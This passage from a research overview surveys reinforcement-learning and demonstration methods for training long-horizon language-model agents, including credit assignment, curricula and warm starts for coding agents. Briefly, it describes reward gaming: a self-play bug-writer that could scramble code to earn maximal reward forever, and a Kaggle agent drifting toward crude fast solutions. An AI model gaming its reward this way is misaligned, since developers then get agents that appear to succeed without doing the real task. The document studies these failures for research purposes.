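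Models could also learn the habits from general text. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that checking and backtracking were rare even there. They selected documents that contained the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained a copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, this copy performed about as well as Qwen. Another copy, trained on the same amount of mathematical text with few of the habits, improved only a little.

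So some models need to be shown certain habits, but it doesn't follow that people have to record themselves. In this experiment a model wrote one set of demonstrations, and existing web pages, rewritten by a model, provided the other. The unanswered question is which habits a long project requires. Returning to an approach set aside days ago may be one of them, and reinforcement learning would have had very few examples of it to strengthen in the two AI agents tested on Kaggle competitions. (Countdown is also a small puzzle, and both models were tiny by today's standards.)

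### Whether training adds abilities or brings them out

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a base model can already do, any ability the base model lacks has to come from elsewhere. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested that premise by giving models many attempts at each problem. It measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

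The number of attempts can change which model scores higher. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% on average and the base model 6%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

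Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models on six sets of mathematics problems, on programming, and on questions about images. Most of the models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Llama-3.1-8B. In nearly every test, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling.

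A model could guess a numerical answer correctly in 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. The overall pattern was the same for programming problems, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test.

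Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference. Six algorithms all remained more than 40 points below what the base model achieved in 256 attempts. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, which helped AlphaStar keep exploring, substantially lowered the success rate over 128 attempts. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that had imitated R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

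This finding is weaker evidence that long projects require demonstrations than it seems, because the base model can catch up only when a task is short enough to get right by luck. In the earlier example of 100 decisions with no chance of repair, a base model that gets each decision right 90% of the time needs about 38,000 attempts, so 256 would almost never be enough. If reinforcement learning raises that accuracy to 99%, the agent needs about three. For practical purposes, the agent can then complete a task that the base model could not, even though the base model was already able to make each decision correctly.

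The dispute matters more for decisions that the base model almost never gets right. If no attempt at the migration includes asking the finance department about its monthly reports, greater reliability at everything else won't correct that omission.

Longer reinforcement learning may enable a model to solve problems that its base model cannot. Yue and colleagues left this possibility open, and one of the programming models they tested had trained for 832 steps. ProRL, a 2025 project at the chip company Nvidia, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning, so the result is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can add to demonstrations than that it can work without them.

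*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers yes to Yue and colleagues' question in its title, for training that follows a curriculum. This is plausible in principle. A test with 256 attempts can't distinguish an ability that a model lacks from one that it shows once in 100,000 attempts. Practice on easier problems might raise that rate to one in 100, and ordinary reinforcement learning could then raise it further. Whether the result is a new ability or an old one brought out is partly a matter of definition. The migration depends on whether some practical sequence of training tasks leads from the base model to a useful pass rate.

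### Worked solutions and records of month-long work

R1-Zero is the best evidence for the premise that language models learned long reasoning without human-written reasoning to imitate. Extending the result to projects requires assuming that the base model is about as well prepared for a project as it was for a mathematics problem. The rough comparison below keeps the earlier assumption that the migration takes 10 million tokens.

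| | Competition problem | Four-week migration |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the work | About 9,000 tokens of reasoning on average for R1, and over 18,000 on the hardest problems | 10 million tokens |
| Usual public record | A worked solution of about a page | The finished code, and perhaps an article of a few pages |
| What the record leaves out | False starts and most of the checking | Nearly all the actions and most of the reasons for them |
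| Pass rate before reinforcement learning | 15.6% on AIME 2024 | Not measured |

A worked solution is incomplete, but it usually contains every step needed to get from the question to the answer. A ten-page article about a database migration has perhaps 7,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of what a full record of the work would contain. It may explain that the team decided to write to both databases, but it won't include the week of testing that led to the decision or the hundreds of commands that followed. R1-Zero's base model would be in the same position if it had been trained on problems, final answers and mathematicians' recollections, with hardly any worked solutions. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning would succeed with such a base model.

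None of these experiments counted records of long work, so this comparison relies on general familiarity with what people publish. Some records are fuller, such as the public histories of open-source software, where a reader can follow a change through months of discussion and revision. These histories still leave out what the developers tried on their own machines and never shared.

The best argument that recordings of long projects are unnecessary is that these projects consist of short steps, and the web has plenty of examples of those, such as how to copy a table without stopping sales, find a slow query or tell a client about a delay. R1-Zero also shows that a model's reasoning can be much longer than its examples. If a page of mathematics is about 700 tokens, R1's average reasoning was more than ten times as long as a typical worked solution. Much of the extra length came from repeating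 short moves, such as trying something, checking it and going back.

It is uncertain how far this extends. The migration is more than 500 times as long as R1's reasoning on the hardest problems, and combining familiar steps can be a separate skill, as Motwani and colleagues showed with chained problems. Choosing the next step in a project also depends on information from weeks earlier, and nobody learns to keep track of that information by reading a page about slow queries.

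But the step that the three engineers missed was short. Many migration guides advise readers to find out early who uses the data, and a base model trained on these guides can repeat the advice when asked. The model may seldom follow the advice unprompted in the first week of a project. If it does so even once in 100 attempts, reinforcement learning can strengthen that behavior, as long as the practice project continues until the end of the month, when the missing report affects the score.

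## Agent experiments that use only the agent's own attempts

Suppose the agent asks the finance department about its reports in one practice migration out of a hundred, and that migration succeeds. Because GRPO credits every step of a rollout equally, the question accumulates more credit than the other steps only after many successful rollouts have included it and many failed ones have not. To reduce the number of rollouts needed, some researchers divide the final reward among the steps of a rollout, and others have the agent practise on shorter or easier tasks first.

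Most of these experiments date from 2026 and use small open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They use no demonstrations of the tasks being trained, but the models had already learned from other demonstrations when they were fine-tuned to follow instructions.

### Dividing the credit after a success

This research often uses two sets of tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house, an agent does chores such as heating an object and putting it away. In WebShop, it searches an imitation shopping site for a product that fits a request. The agent gets a reward only at the end of each attempt. Before any training on these tasks, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 succeeded in 14.8% of attempts at the chores and 7.8% at the shopping. Ordinary GRPO, which gives every step in an attempt equal credit, raised these figures to 77.6% and 66.1%, so equal credit works fairly well for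 tasks of this length.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out another fault in GRPO besides equal credit. GRPO compares every step with the average result from the start of the task. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success at the start and a 90% chance once it has found the right object. If it then succeeds, GRPO gives the easy last steps as much credit as the step that found the object.

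Their method, HCAPO, uses the model to judge its own steps once the result is known:

1. After a rollout succeeds, the program takes the model back to each situation in it and adds the successful outcome to the prompt.
2. It measures how probable the model now finds the action it took there. The model doesn't have to write anything new, so this takes only about 8% of the training time.
3. It divides that figure by the average for the whole rollout. The result, ρ, is above 1 for actions that make more sense than average in view of the outcome. The program keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2.
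4. It multiplies the final reward by ρ, rescales the result and adds it to the usual GRPO credit.

HCAPO reached 91.4% on the chores and 73.8% on the shopping. The agent took about 5.8 steps per shopping task, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. But GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same situation in different rollouts, had reached 90.8% and 72.8%. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. More exact credit clearly helps on these tasks, but the method of calculating it seems to matter little.

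HCAPO can give too little credit to early steps, which would be a serious weakness in a long project. Tan and colleagues found that the model easily identified the final cleaning of an object as useful, but sometimes gave low scores to the earlier steps of walking to a place or opening a container. They corrected for this by averaging each step's credit with the next step's, which raised success on the chores to 96.9%. This moves credit back by one step, whereas the benefit of asking the finance department appears weeks later. HCAPO also reduces the reward by 5% for each step between an action and the end, so an action 100 steps before the end starts with 0.6% of it. A developer could change that setting, but the model would still have to identify which early steps mattered.

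HCAPO also cannot find the good steps in a failed rollout, because the final reward is zero and multiplying it by ρ gives zero for every step.

### Turns that the agent cites itself

*Self-Credit*, from researchers at Meta and two universities, tests a method of the same name on longer tasks. Its main test is BrowseComp-Plus, in which an agent must combine facts from a large collection of documents. For one question, the agent must find the title of a hit song from the singer's star sign, the age at which he joined a gang, and how long a guest performer's father spent in prison.

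Whenever the agent's working text reaches 16,384 tokens, the agent writes a summary and continues from that alone. It also lists the few earlier turns that it considers decisive. The training program then compares these citations across 16 rollouts on the same question and adjusts the credit or blame for each cited turn:

| Result of the rollout | Where else agents cited a matching turn | Multiplier |
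|---|---|---|
| Success | In at least one other success and no failures | 2.5 |
| Success | Nowhere else | 1.5 |
| Success | In at least one failure | 1 |
| Failure | In at least one other failure and no successes | 1.5 at first, falling to 1 during training |

All other turns keep the ordinary credit. Two searches count as matching if they return mostly the same documents.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 40.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 27.7% after GRPO. For a 32-billion-parameter model the figures were 47.0% and 33.3%. Part of the gain comes from the summaries, because the agents trained by GRPO couldn't write any. A version with summaries but equal credit scored 32.1% and 36.9%. The better division of credit therefore accounts for about 8 points with the smaller model and 10 with the larger one. (There were only 83 test questions, so each is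 worth more than a point.)

The agent's citations contain useful information, but the program has to check them against actual results. When the researchers removed the extra blame for turns cited only in failures, the smaller model's score fell to 26.5%, below GRPO. The model kept searching instead of committing to an answer, probably because cited turns received extra credit. Citing turns at random gave 32.5%, about the same as giving every turn equal credit.

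This check depends on agents doing comparable things. Sixteen agents searching the same collection for the same answer often find the same documents, but sixteen attempts at a migration may have little in common by the third week. The method also treats each turn as contributing independently to the result. *Self-Credit* acknowledges that this is an approximation, since an agent can't open a document before finding it.

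Omissions are harder still, because an agent that never asked the finance department has no turn to cite for that mistake.

### Branches from a successful attempt

If at least one rollout includes the right step, other rollouts can try it too. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of this idea called TriGRPO. When a rollout succeeds, the program stores its situations and actions. If another rollout reaches one of those situations and the agent is about to act differently, the program creates a branch in which the agent takes the stored action and then continues on its own. The program compares the branch's result with the original rollout's. It also trains the model to imitate the inserted action, which serves as a very short demonstration produced by the model itself.

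The paper proves that borrowing an action in this way can't hurt on average. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between the weekend copy, which leads to success 1% of the time, and writing to both databases, which does so 10% of the time. Its average success rate is 5.5%. Ten out of eleven successful rollouts will have chosen to write to both databases, so an agent that copies the choice from a randomly chosen success will succeed 9.2% of the time. In general the expected gain is

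Var(q) / h,

where q is the chance of success after each possible action, and h is its average under the current policy. The gain is zero only if all the actions the agent might take are equally good. The proof requires the two situations to be the same in every respect that matters later.

TriGRPO scored 93.8% on the ALFWorld chores with both the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, while GRPO scored 72.9% and 77.6%, respectively. TriGRPO also improved accuracy on search questions, where agents had at most 10 turns.

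A further test bears on the worry that success by chance is too rare. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model attempted each of 128 test chores 64 times, and it never succeeded at 40 of them. After training with TriGRPO, it succeeded in 70.6% of attempts at those 40. GRPO still reached 38.1%. The agent had practised on other chores of the same six types, and what it learned from its successes there carried over. (At a pass rate of 1%, a model would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time.)

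Much of TriGRPO's advantage comes from a simpler change. When every rollout on a task fails, GRPO has no difference in results to learn from. TriGRPO also compares each result with the agent's past results on the same task and on tasks of the same type, so a group of failures still produces a negative score. Removing this comparison lowered success from 93.8% to 81.9%, while removing the credit from branches lowered it to 89.8%. But a negative score only makes the agent less likely to repeat what it did. If all its migrations failed because of the billing report, the score would not lead it to the finance department.

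Zhao and colleagues say the method's main limits are that it requires exactly matching situations and the ability to restart from the middle. Neither is possible in the migration, except in parts of the test system.

### Long tasks made from short ones

The agent could solve unfamiliar chores because it had practised on easier ones of the same kind. Long projects rarely come with many easier versions, so developers may have to construct them. Motwani and colleagues show one way to do this with the chained word problems described earlier. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, and the next problem uses ten times that amount as the price of a wallet. The buyer needs another $5, and the last problem uses that 5 as the number of pages in a letter. The model sees all the problems at once, and only its final answer counts.

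They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 steps on chains of two, and so on up to five. For comparison, they used the same amount of computing power to train on single problems alone. The table gives the percentage of chains solved in one attempt.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on gradually longer chains |
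|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

The two kinds of training produced nearly the same accuracy on single problems, so the difference must come from connecting them. Motwani and colleagues model the chance of success at each step as p, the probability of solving the problem on its own, times σ, the probability of handling the extra demands of its place in the chain. Their results imply that σ for the second problem was 0.51 before training, 0.49 after training on single problems, and 0.79 after training on longer chains. In this small but clear case, practice on single problems didn't develop the skill of connecting them.

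The researchers also gave the models up to 128 tries at chains of six, seven and eight problems, which are longer than any in the training. With that many tries, the model trained on single problems did no better than the starting model, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the model trained on longer chains stayed well ahead. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to solve problems that the starting model almost never solves, without anyone showing it a solution. The training also helped with some unrelated tasks, raising accuracy on propositional logic from 22.9% to 47.1%, though accuracy on geometry fell slightly from an already low level.

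It is less clear whether the chains could keep getting longer. Adding a training stage with chains of five problems raised accuracy on those chains only from 9.2% to 9.8%, since training on shorter chains had already produced most of the gain. Longer training at each stage might have raised accuracy further. The order of the tasks also mattered. Training on a random mix of lengths, with the same computing power, reduced accuracy on chains of two to 12.7%, far below that of the starting model.

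In another experiment, Motwani and colleagues tested how many long problems the curriculum needs. They compared four curricula with the same total number of problems but different shares of long ones. Curricula with moderately more short problems reached about the same accuracy as an even mix, but only after training on more tokens. So a developer can partly make up for a shortage of long problems with more computing power. The long problems came with known answers but no recordings of anyone solving them, which makes the result more encouraging for the view that recordings are unnecessary.

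Dependencies between parts are harder to see in a real project than in these chains of word problems. The text of a chain marks exactly where each earlier answer is needed, but in the first week of the migration the agent has no indication that a report at the end of the month will matter.

### Hints and starts near the goal

Developers can also keep the task at full length and help the agent through it. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) changed the messages an agent receives from its environment during training. In the first half of training, the messages sometimes included suggestions of valid actions at the start of an attempt. In the second half, they sometimes included extra information later in the attempt, such as which parts of the task the agent had completed. The agents then took the tests without this help.

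The researchers trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with three reinforcement learning algorithms. One set of tasks was elementary science experiments in a text simulation, with 15 steps per attempt, and the other required calling software tools. The help raised scores by 2.8 points on average, and by 1.6 to 7.0 points on the science experiments.

In those experiments, the suggested actions came from expert trajectories supplied with the benchmark. The model didn't learn to imitate these trajectories directly, but a person or program had to solve the tasks first. The information about progress came from the simulator's rules for checking the task, which is closer to what a developer could provide for a migration.

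The hints may also have made some agents less careful. On tasks where the user's request lacked a necessary detail, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse after training with hints under all three algorithms, in one case falling from 41% to 34%. The 8-billion-parameter model did not get worse on these tasks, so the problem may be limited to small models. It still matters here, because the agent handling the billing report needs to notice that something is missing from the request.

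When Yuan and colleagues tried the method on AppWorld, a harder set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, neither model ever earned a reward, even with the extra feedback. Advocates of recordings expect this kind of failure. The result shows that this particular feedback was too weak for these models, but not that only human recordings would have worked. The researchers did not try starting with easier app tasks.

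*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts training near the goal and moves the starting point back along a successful trajectory, as Salimans and Chen did in Montezuma's Revenge. Once the agent can do the whole task, it explores from the beginning in a second stage, so that it also learns to handle situations outside the known solution.

The program assigns credit separately to the opening moves from each starting point and to the rest of the attempt. It samples eight openings, then continues twice from every distinct situation they reach. Suppose four openings lead to a situation where both continuations succeed, and the other four lead to a situation where only one continuation succeeds. The success rates are 100% and 50%, averaging 75%, so each opening in the first group gets a credit of +0.25 and each in the second gets −0.25. The program compares continuations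 only with others from the same situation. An agent can thus get credit for reaching a good position even if the attempt later fails.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, this method reached 96.1% on the chores and 82.6% on the shopping, the best shopping result among these methods. With a smaller model, GRPO alone reached 56.8% on the shopping tasks, and starting from points on successful trajectories gave 68.8%. Adding the second stage raised this to 74.7%, and adding the separate credit raised it to 80.2%.

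This curriculum needs a complete successful trajectory for every training task, although the agent could in principle supply one itself by succeeding through luck. The first stage also narrowed the agent's behaviour. The agent's eight openings initially led to about four different situations on average, but to only 2.2 by the end of that stage. The number recovered only when the agent began to explore on its own. If developers used recordings of a migration this way, they would want a similar second stage of independent exploration. They would also need a way to restart the project from the middle, a requirement that Du and colleagues list as a limitation.

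### From 100 turns to four weeks

Even the longest of these training tasks are very short compared with the migration.

| Training task | Longest attempt allowed |
|---|---|
| Search questions in Zhao and colleagues' tests | 10 turns |
| Shopping in WebShop | 15 turns |
| Science experiments with hints | 15 turns |
| Household chores in ALFWorld | 50 turns |
| Chained word problems | Five problems in a single answer |
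| BrowseComp-Plus in *Self-Credit* | 100 turns, with up to 10 summaries |
| The four-week migration | About 10 million tokens, or 480 hours of engineers' work |

If an agent in *Self-Credit* used all ten summaries and wrote each one as soon as it reached the limit, it would go through about 180,000 tokens. The migration is about 55 times as long. Typical attempts were also much shorter than the maximum. Trained agents took 38 or 39 turns on average.

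The difference is larger than the number of turns suggests. In Tan and colleagues' household and shopping tasks, the agent's prompt contained only its two most recent actions and observations, so an agent can evidently do well at these tasks while remembering very little. In the migration, a choice in the fourth week may depend on something an engineer said in the first. BrowseComp-Plus and the chained problems require an agent to keep track of earlier results, but over thousands of tokens rather than millions.

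Within this short range, better credit assignment seems to matter more as tasks get longer. With the 7-billion-parameter model, TriGRPO led GRPO by 9 points on chores with one object to put away and by 27 points on chores with two. On search questions with a smaller model, the lead was 6 points when one document was enough and 15 when the agent had to combine several. The lead grew partly because GRPO had less room for improvement on the easier tasks. Still, the methods' advantage didn't shrink as tasks got longer, and we would expect it to if they worked only on very short tasks.

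These results weaken the claim that training can't spread credit over many steps. Training can spread it over tens of turns, even with equal credit, and does so better when the program divides the credit sensibly. The results don't show how many more rollouts an agent would need at thousands of turns, and the theorems allow anything from proportional to exponential growth. To find out which applies, researchers would have to train the same model on tasks of different lengths, such as 50, 500 and 5,000 turns, and count the rollouts needed at each length.

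The computing required would not by itself rule out such training. Tan and colleagues' household runs used 150 rounds of 128 rollouts, or 19,200 in total. The same number of migrations, at 10 million tokens each, would take 192 billion tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have taken about 53 billion tokens if they averaged 10,000 each, and a large developer could process several times as many. But the 192 billion figure assumes that an agent needs no more attempts to learn a migration than to learn a household task such as heating an apple. If it needed 50 times as many, the total would be nearly 10 trillion tokens.

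Time could be a tighter limit. The rollouts in a round can run in parallel, but each round has to wait for the one before. 150 rounds would take more than eleven years if every migration took four weeks, and five months if each took a day. The agent's speed on a practice migration therefore matters as much as how well the program divides the credit, and that speed depends partly on customers and colleagues.

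All the successful experiments also started with models that could do some of the tasks. The lowest starting score on the main tests was 3.6%, for the smaller model on BrowseComp-Plus. On AppWorld, where the models never earned a reward, the extra feedback did not get training started.

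## Agent experiments that compare starts with and without demonstrations

When a model never earns a reward, as on the AppWorld tasks, the usual remedy is a warm start, which means training it on demonstrations first. Most of the evidence on how many demonstrations this takes and who must provide them comes from coding agents. Their main test is SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real program so that its tests pass.

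### Software agents without a warm start

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent that learned from its own attempts alone. Its developers trained Qwen3-32B on 4,500 software tasks for six days on 64 GPUs. The reward was 1 if the agent's change passed the tests and 0 otherwise. Over 200 training steps, the share of problems the agent solved in one attempt rose from 23% to 42.2%. It also began to check unusual inputs and run the program's existing tests, without anyone showing it how.

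Qwen3-32B could already reason, follow instructions and solve almost a quarter of the problems before this training, which the developers call "from scratch". At that pass rate, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 88% of the time. Two other collections of practice tasks produced little improvement, often because every attempt at a task failed.

DeepSWE still practised on tasks drawn from people's work. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had the model write its own tasks:

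1. The model explores a real program, works out how to run its tests, and breaks the program by deleting code or undoing past changes. It also deletes the tests that would reveal the damage.
2. A checking script confirms that the damage really makes tests fail.
3. The same model, now in the role of repairer, receives the broken program and the deleted tests. It earns +1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise.
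4. Some failed repairs become new tasks, because they contain the kind of mistakes that programmers make by accident.

The bug-writer's reward also depends on the share s of repair attempts that succeed. It is 1 − 1.8s when s is between 0 and 1, and −0.8 when all the attempts succeed or all fail. With eight attempts per bug, the bug-writer does best when about 20% of repairs succeed. The reward is meant to keep the tasks at a useful difficulty, as an equal opponent does in Go, but a simpler reward that ignored s worked almost as well.

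Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. A run that used the same settings but trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests scored lower throughout.

People contributed in other ways. The starting model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and people had written the programs it broke. Training worked best when the bug-writer could also undo changes recorded in a program's history. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the model tended to change a single line, and the repairer learned less.

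Wei and colleagues also explain why they wouldn't let self-play run indefinitely. A clever enough bug-writer could make a program fail at random 80% of the time and scramble the code so that nobody could find the cause. It would then earn its best reward forever while the repairer learned nothing. For migrations, a similar bug-writer could hide a month-end report in a test company's systems for the agent to find, but someone would have to know that such reports are worth hiding.

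### A warm start from the model's own successes

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, started with a weaker model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, mainly because it often wrote commands in the wrong format. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 other tasks and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, about 9% of all attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on those attempts, skipping any turn with a formatting error.

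This raised the score to 20.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39.0%. The demonstrations contained only things the model could already do, so they mainly made it more reliable. The share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts also grew, from 31.0% initially to 43.0% after the warm start and 58.4% after reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that starting models catch up with trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts, and a test with only ten attempts can't rule that out here.

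Golubev and colleagues list results for their own software agent and several others. The three that had no stronger model to learn from, including theirs and DeepSWE, scored between 21.6% and 42.2%. Six that had imitated a stronger model scored between 20.6% and 40.2%. The agents differed in size, practice tasks and many other ways, but in mid-2025 an agent could evidently get competitive results without learning from a stronger model.

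### The same model with and without a warm start

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *OpenThoughts-Agent*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of DeepSWE's starting model, with and without a warm start on up to 10,000 demonstrations by another model, GLM-4.7. They tested it on SWE-bench problems, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent works by typing commands, and on an easier set of such command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

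| Training of Qwen3-8B | SWE-bench Verified, 100 problems | Easier terminal tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| Warm start only | 23.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 |
| Warm start, then reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 |

Reinforcement learning alone improved this model on the easier terminal tasks but made it worse at fixing software. After a warm start on demonstrations, reinforcement learning added 12 points on the software problems. The model's low starting score was partly due to format, as in the work of Golubev and colleagues. Untrained Qwen3-8B solved 13.2% of the full SWE-bench Verified when it used the set of tools that suited it best.

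The choice of practice tasks mattered as much as whether reinforcement learning was used. From the same warm start, training on eight different collections of tasks led to scores between 21.0% and 35.7% on the software problems. The best collection consisted of short programming puzzles with solutions of about 20 lines and no large program to search through. Raoof and colleagues report that the agent learned to replace repeated searching and deliberation with a shorter routine of exploring, editing and submitting. In Motwani and colleagues' experiment, however, practice on word problems one at a time did not improve performance on chains of them. The results may differ because the software agent's demonstrations had already taught it to connect many steps, so it only needed to carry out each step better.

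Pass rates roughly explain why DeepSWE could do without demonstrations and Qwen3-8B could not. In Yuan and colleagues' science experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model started with a pass rate of 3.9% but reached 28.9% by reinforcement learning alone, before they added hints. That 3.9% average may include some tasks the model nearly always fails and others it often solves, and training can begin with the ones it often solves.

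Researchers sometimes choose such tasks deliberately. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) used 12 Kaggle competitions in which a 3-billion-parameter model could already produce a valid entry. They gave it small amounts of credit for steps such as loading the data, and after training it beat a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 8 of the 12. However, their training program received results from quick attempts sooner and more often, so the agent drifted towards crude solutions that ran in under a second. They corrected this by weighting each attempt by its duration. The problem would be worse in long projects. Without such a correction, an agent practising migrations might prefer the weekend copy because its result arrives sooner.

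### Learning from the consequences of actions

A demonstration shows what the expert did, but not what would have happened otherwise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, add that missing information without using any reward. Their method begins with a set of expert demonstrations, and the model then explores around them:

1. At each situation s in a demonstration, the model proposes several actions that the expert did not take.
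2. The program carries out each action a and records the situation s′ that follows, such as an error message or a new web page.
3. In one version of the method, the model learns to predict these results, by minimising −Σ log p(s′ | s, a). It then imitates the demonstrations in the ordinary way.
4. In the other version, the model compares the results and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

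In a shopping task with a $20 budget, for example, the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt and the model tries a $30 red one. The red shirt is explained to be the worse choice because it exceeds the budget, a lesson that applies to other products.

Both versions beat plain imitation on all eight sets of tasks, with each of three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On WebShop, the smallest model scored 41.8% with imitation and 60.2% when it also learned to predict results. Explanations based on real results raised an 8-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 47.3% to 58.2%, but explanations the model wrote without trying the alternatives lowered it to 25.0%.

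The method also reduces the number of demonstrations an agent needs. It did better than plain imitation of the full set of demonstrations while using an eighth of them on WebShop and half of them on the household chores in ALFWorld.

Zhang and colleagues then applied GRPO to these models, changing only the starting point. Models that had learned from consequences finished highest, and plain imitators finished lower. Models without demonstrations finished last on all three sets of tasks, and their training was unstable. But in Tan and colleagues' experiments, GRPO without demonstrations brought Qwen2.5-7B almost to the 78.1% that imitation reached here on the household chores, and well above imitation's 51.6% on WebShop. The set-ups differed, but on these tasks a warm start seems to reduce the training needed and make it steadier, without being necessary.

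With a recording of the three engineers, an agent could use this method to learn about the weekend copy. At the point where the engineers tested a sample, the agent could start the full copy instead, see that it was slow, and write down why testing first was better. The billing report is harder to learn about, because the method records only the immediate result of each action, and nothing looks wrong right after the agent skips the question to the finance department.

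### When imitation leaves reinforcement learning nothing to add

DeepSWE's developers also tried starting with demonstrations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on trajectories from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, with and without written reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning to the four resulting models. None of the models improved in 100 iterations.

The models trained first by imitation started at a little under 40%, close to where DeepSWE finished after 200 steps. Both routes may therefore have reached the limit of that training recipe, so the failed attempts do not show that imitation ruined the model for exploration. Qwen3-32B itself could score higher, since Raoof and colleagues later brought it to 54.0% by imitation alone. Together AI also cautions against reading too much into the failed attempts.

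Sagtani and Garg provide better evidence of harm from imitation. In their experiment, reinforcement learning added nothing after imitation because the model repeated the same mistake in every attempt. Raoof and colleagues advise starting from an "undertrained" imitator, which leaves more room for reinforcement learning. However, their supporting comparison includes reinforcement learning from only one fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show that more imitation would have done worse.

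Reinforcement learning after a warm start sometimes fails to improve a model because of the reward. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks that could take more than 300 turns. Their first run after a warm start used a pass-or-fail reward and never exceeded its starting score. A later run, which gave credit for each check the agent's work passed, raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%. The runs may also have differed in their practice tasks. Still, a developer who saw only the first run could easily have blamed the demonstrations.

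### Small sets that start learning and large sets that supply the skill

Before reinforcement learning, demonstrations can teach a model just enough to succeed sometimes, so that it learns most of the skill from its own attempts, or they can teach it most of the skill directly. DeepSeek-R1's few thousand examples did something close to the first, while AlphaStar learned much of its skill from 971,000 replays.

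The table gives SWE-bench Verified scores, except in the last two rows, which give Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores. Scores for the same model differ between rows because the researchers used different tools and, in the third row, only a sample of the problems.

| Starting model | Demonstrations | Score at the start | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (DeepSWE) | None | 23.0% | – | 42.2% |
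| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6,548 of its own successes | 11.4% | 20.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Up to 10,000 by GLM-4.7 | 5.3% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100,000 by GLM-4.7 | 29.1% | 54.0% | Not tried |
| Qwen3.5-122B (T1) | Number not stated | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,852 by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 60.7% | Not tried |

In the second and fifth rows, demonstrations did the first job, since reinforcement learning contributed most of the gain. The fourth row is the clearest case of the second job. The agent trained by imitation there also became more versatile, averaging 44.8% over seven sets of tasks that included finance and medical records. Two agents trained from the same model by reinforcement learning alone, on about 4,500 software tasks, averaged about 27%. The untrained model averaged 22.8%. This fits Ord's suspicion that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills,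 although the imitating agent had also seen a wider range of tasks. Other developers combine a large set of demonstrations with reinforcement learning. *SWE-Master* (2026), for example, describes a software agent that imitated about 60,000 examples before reinforcement learning.

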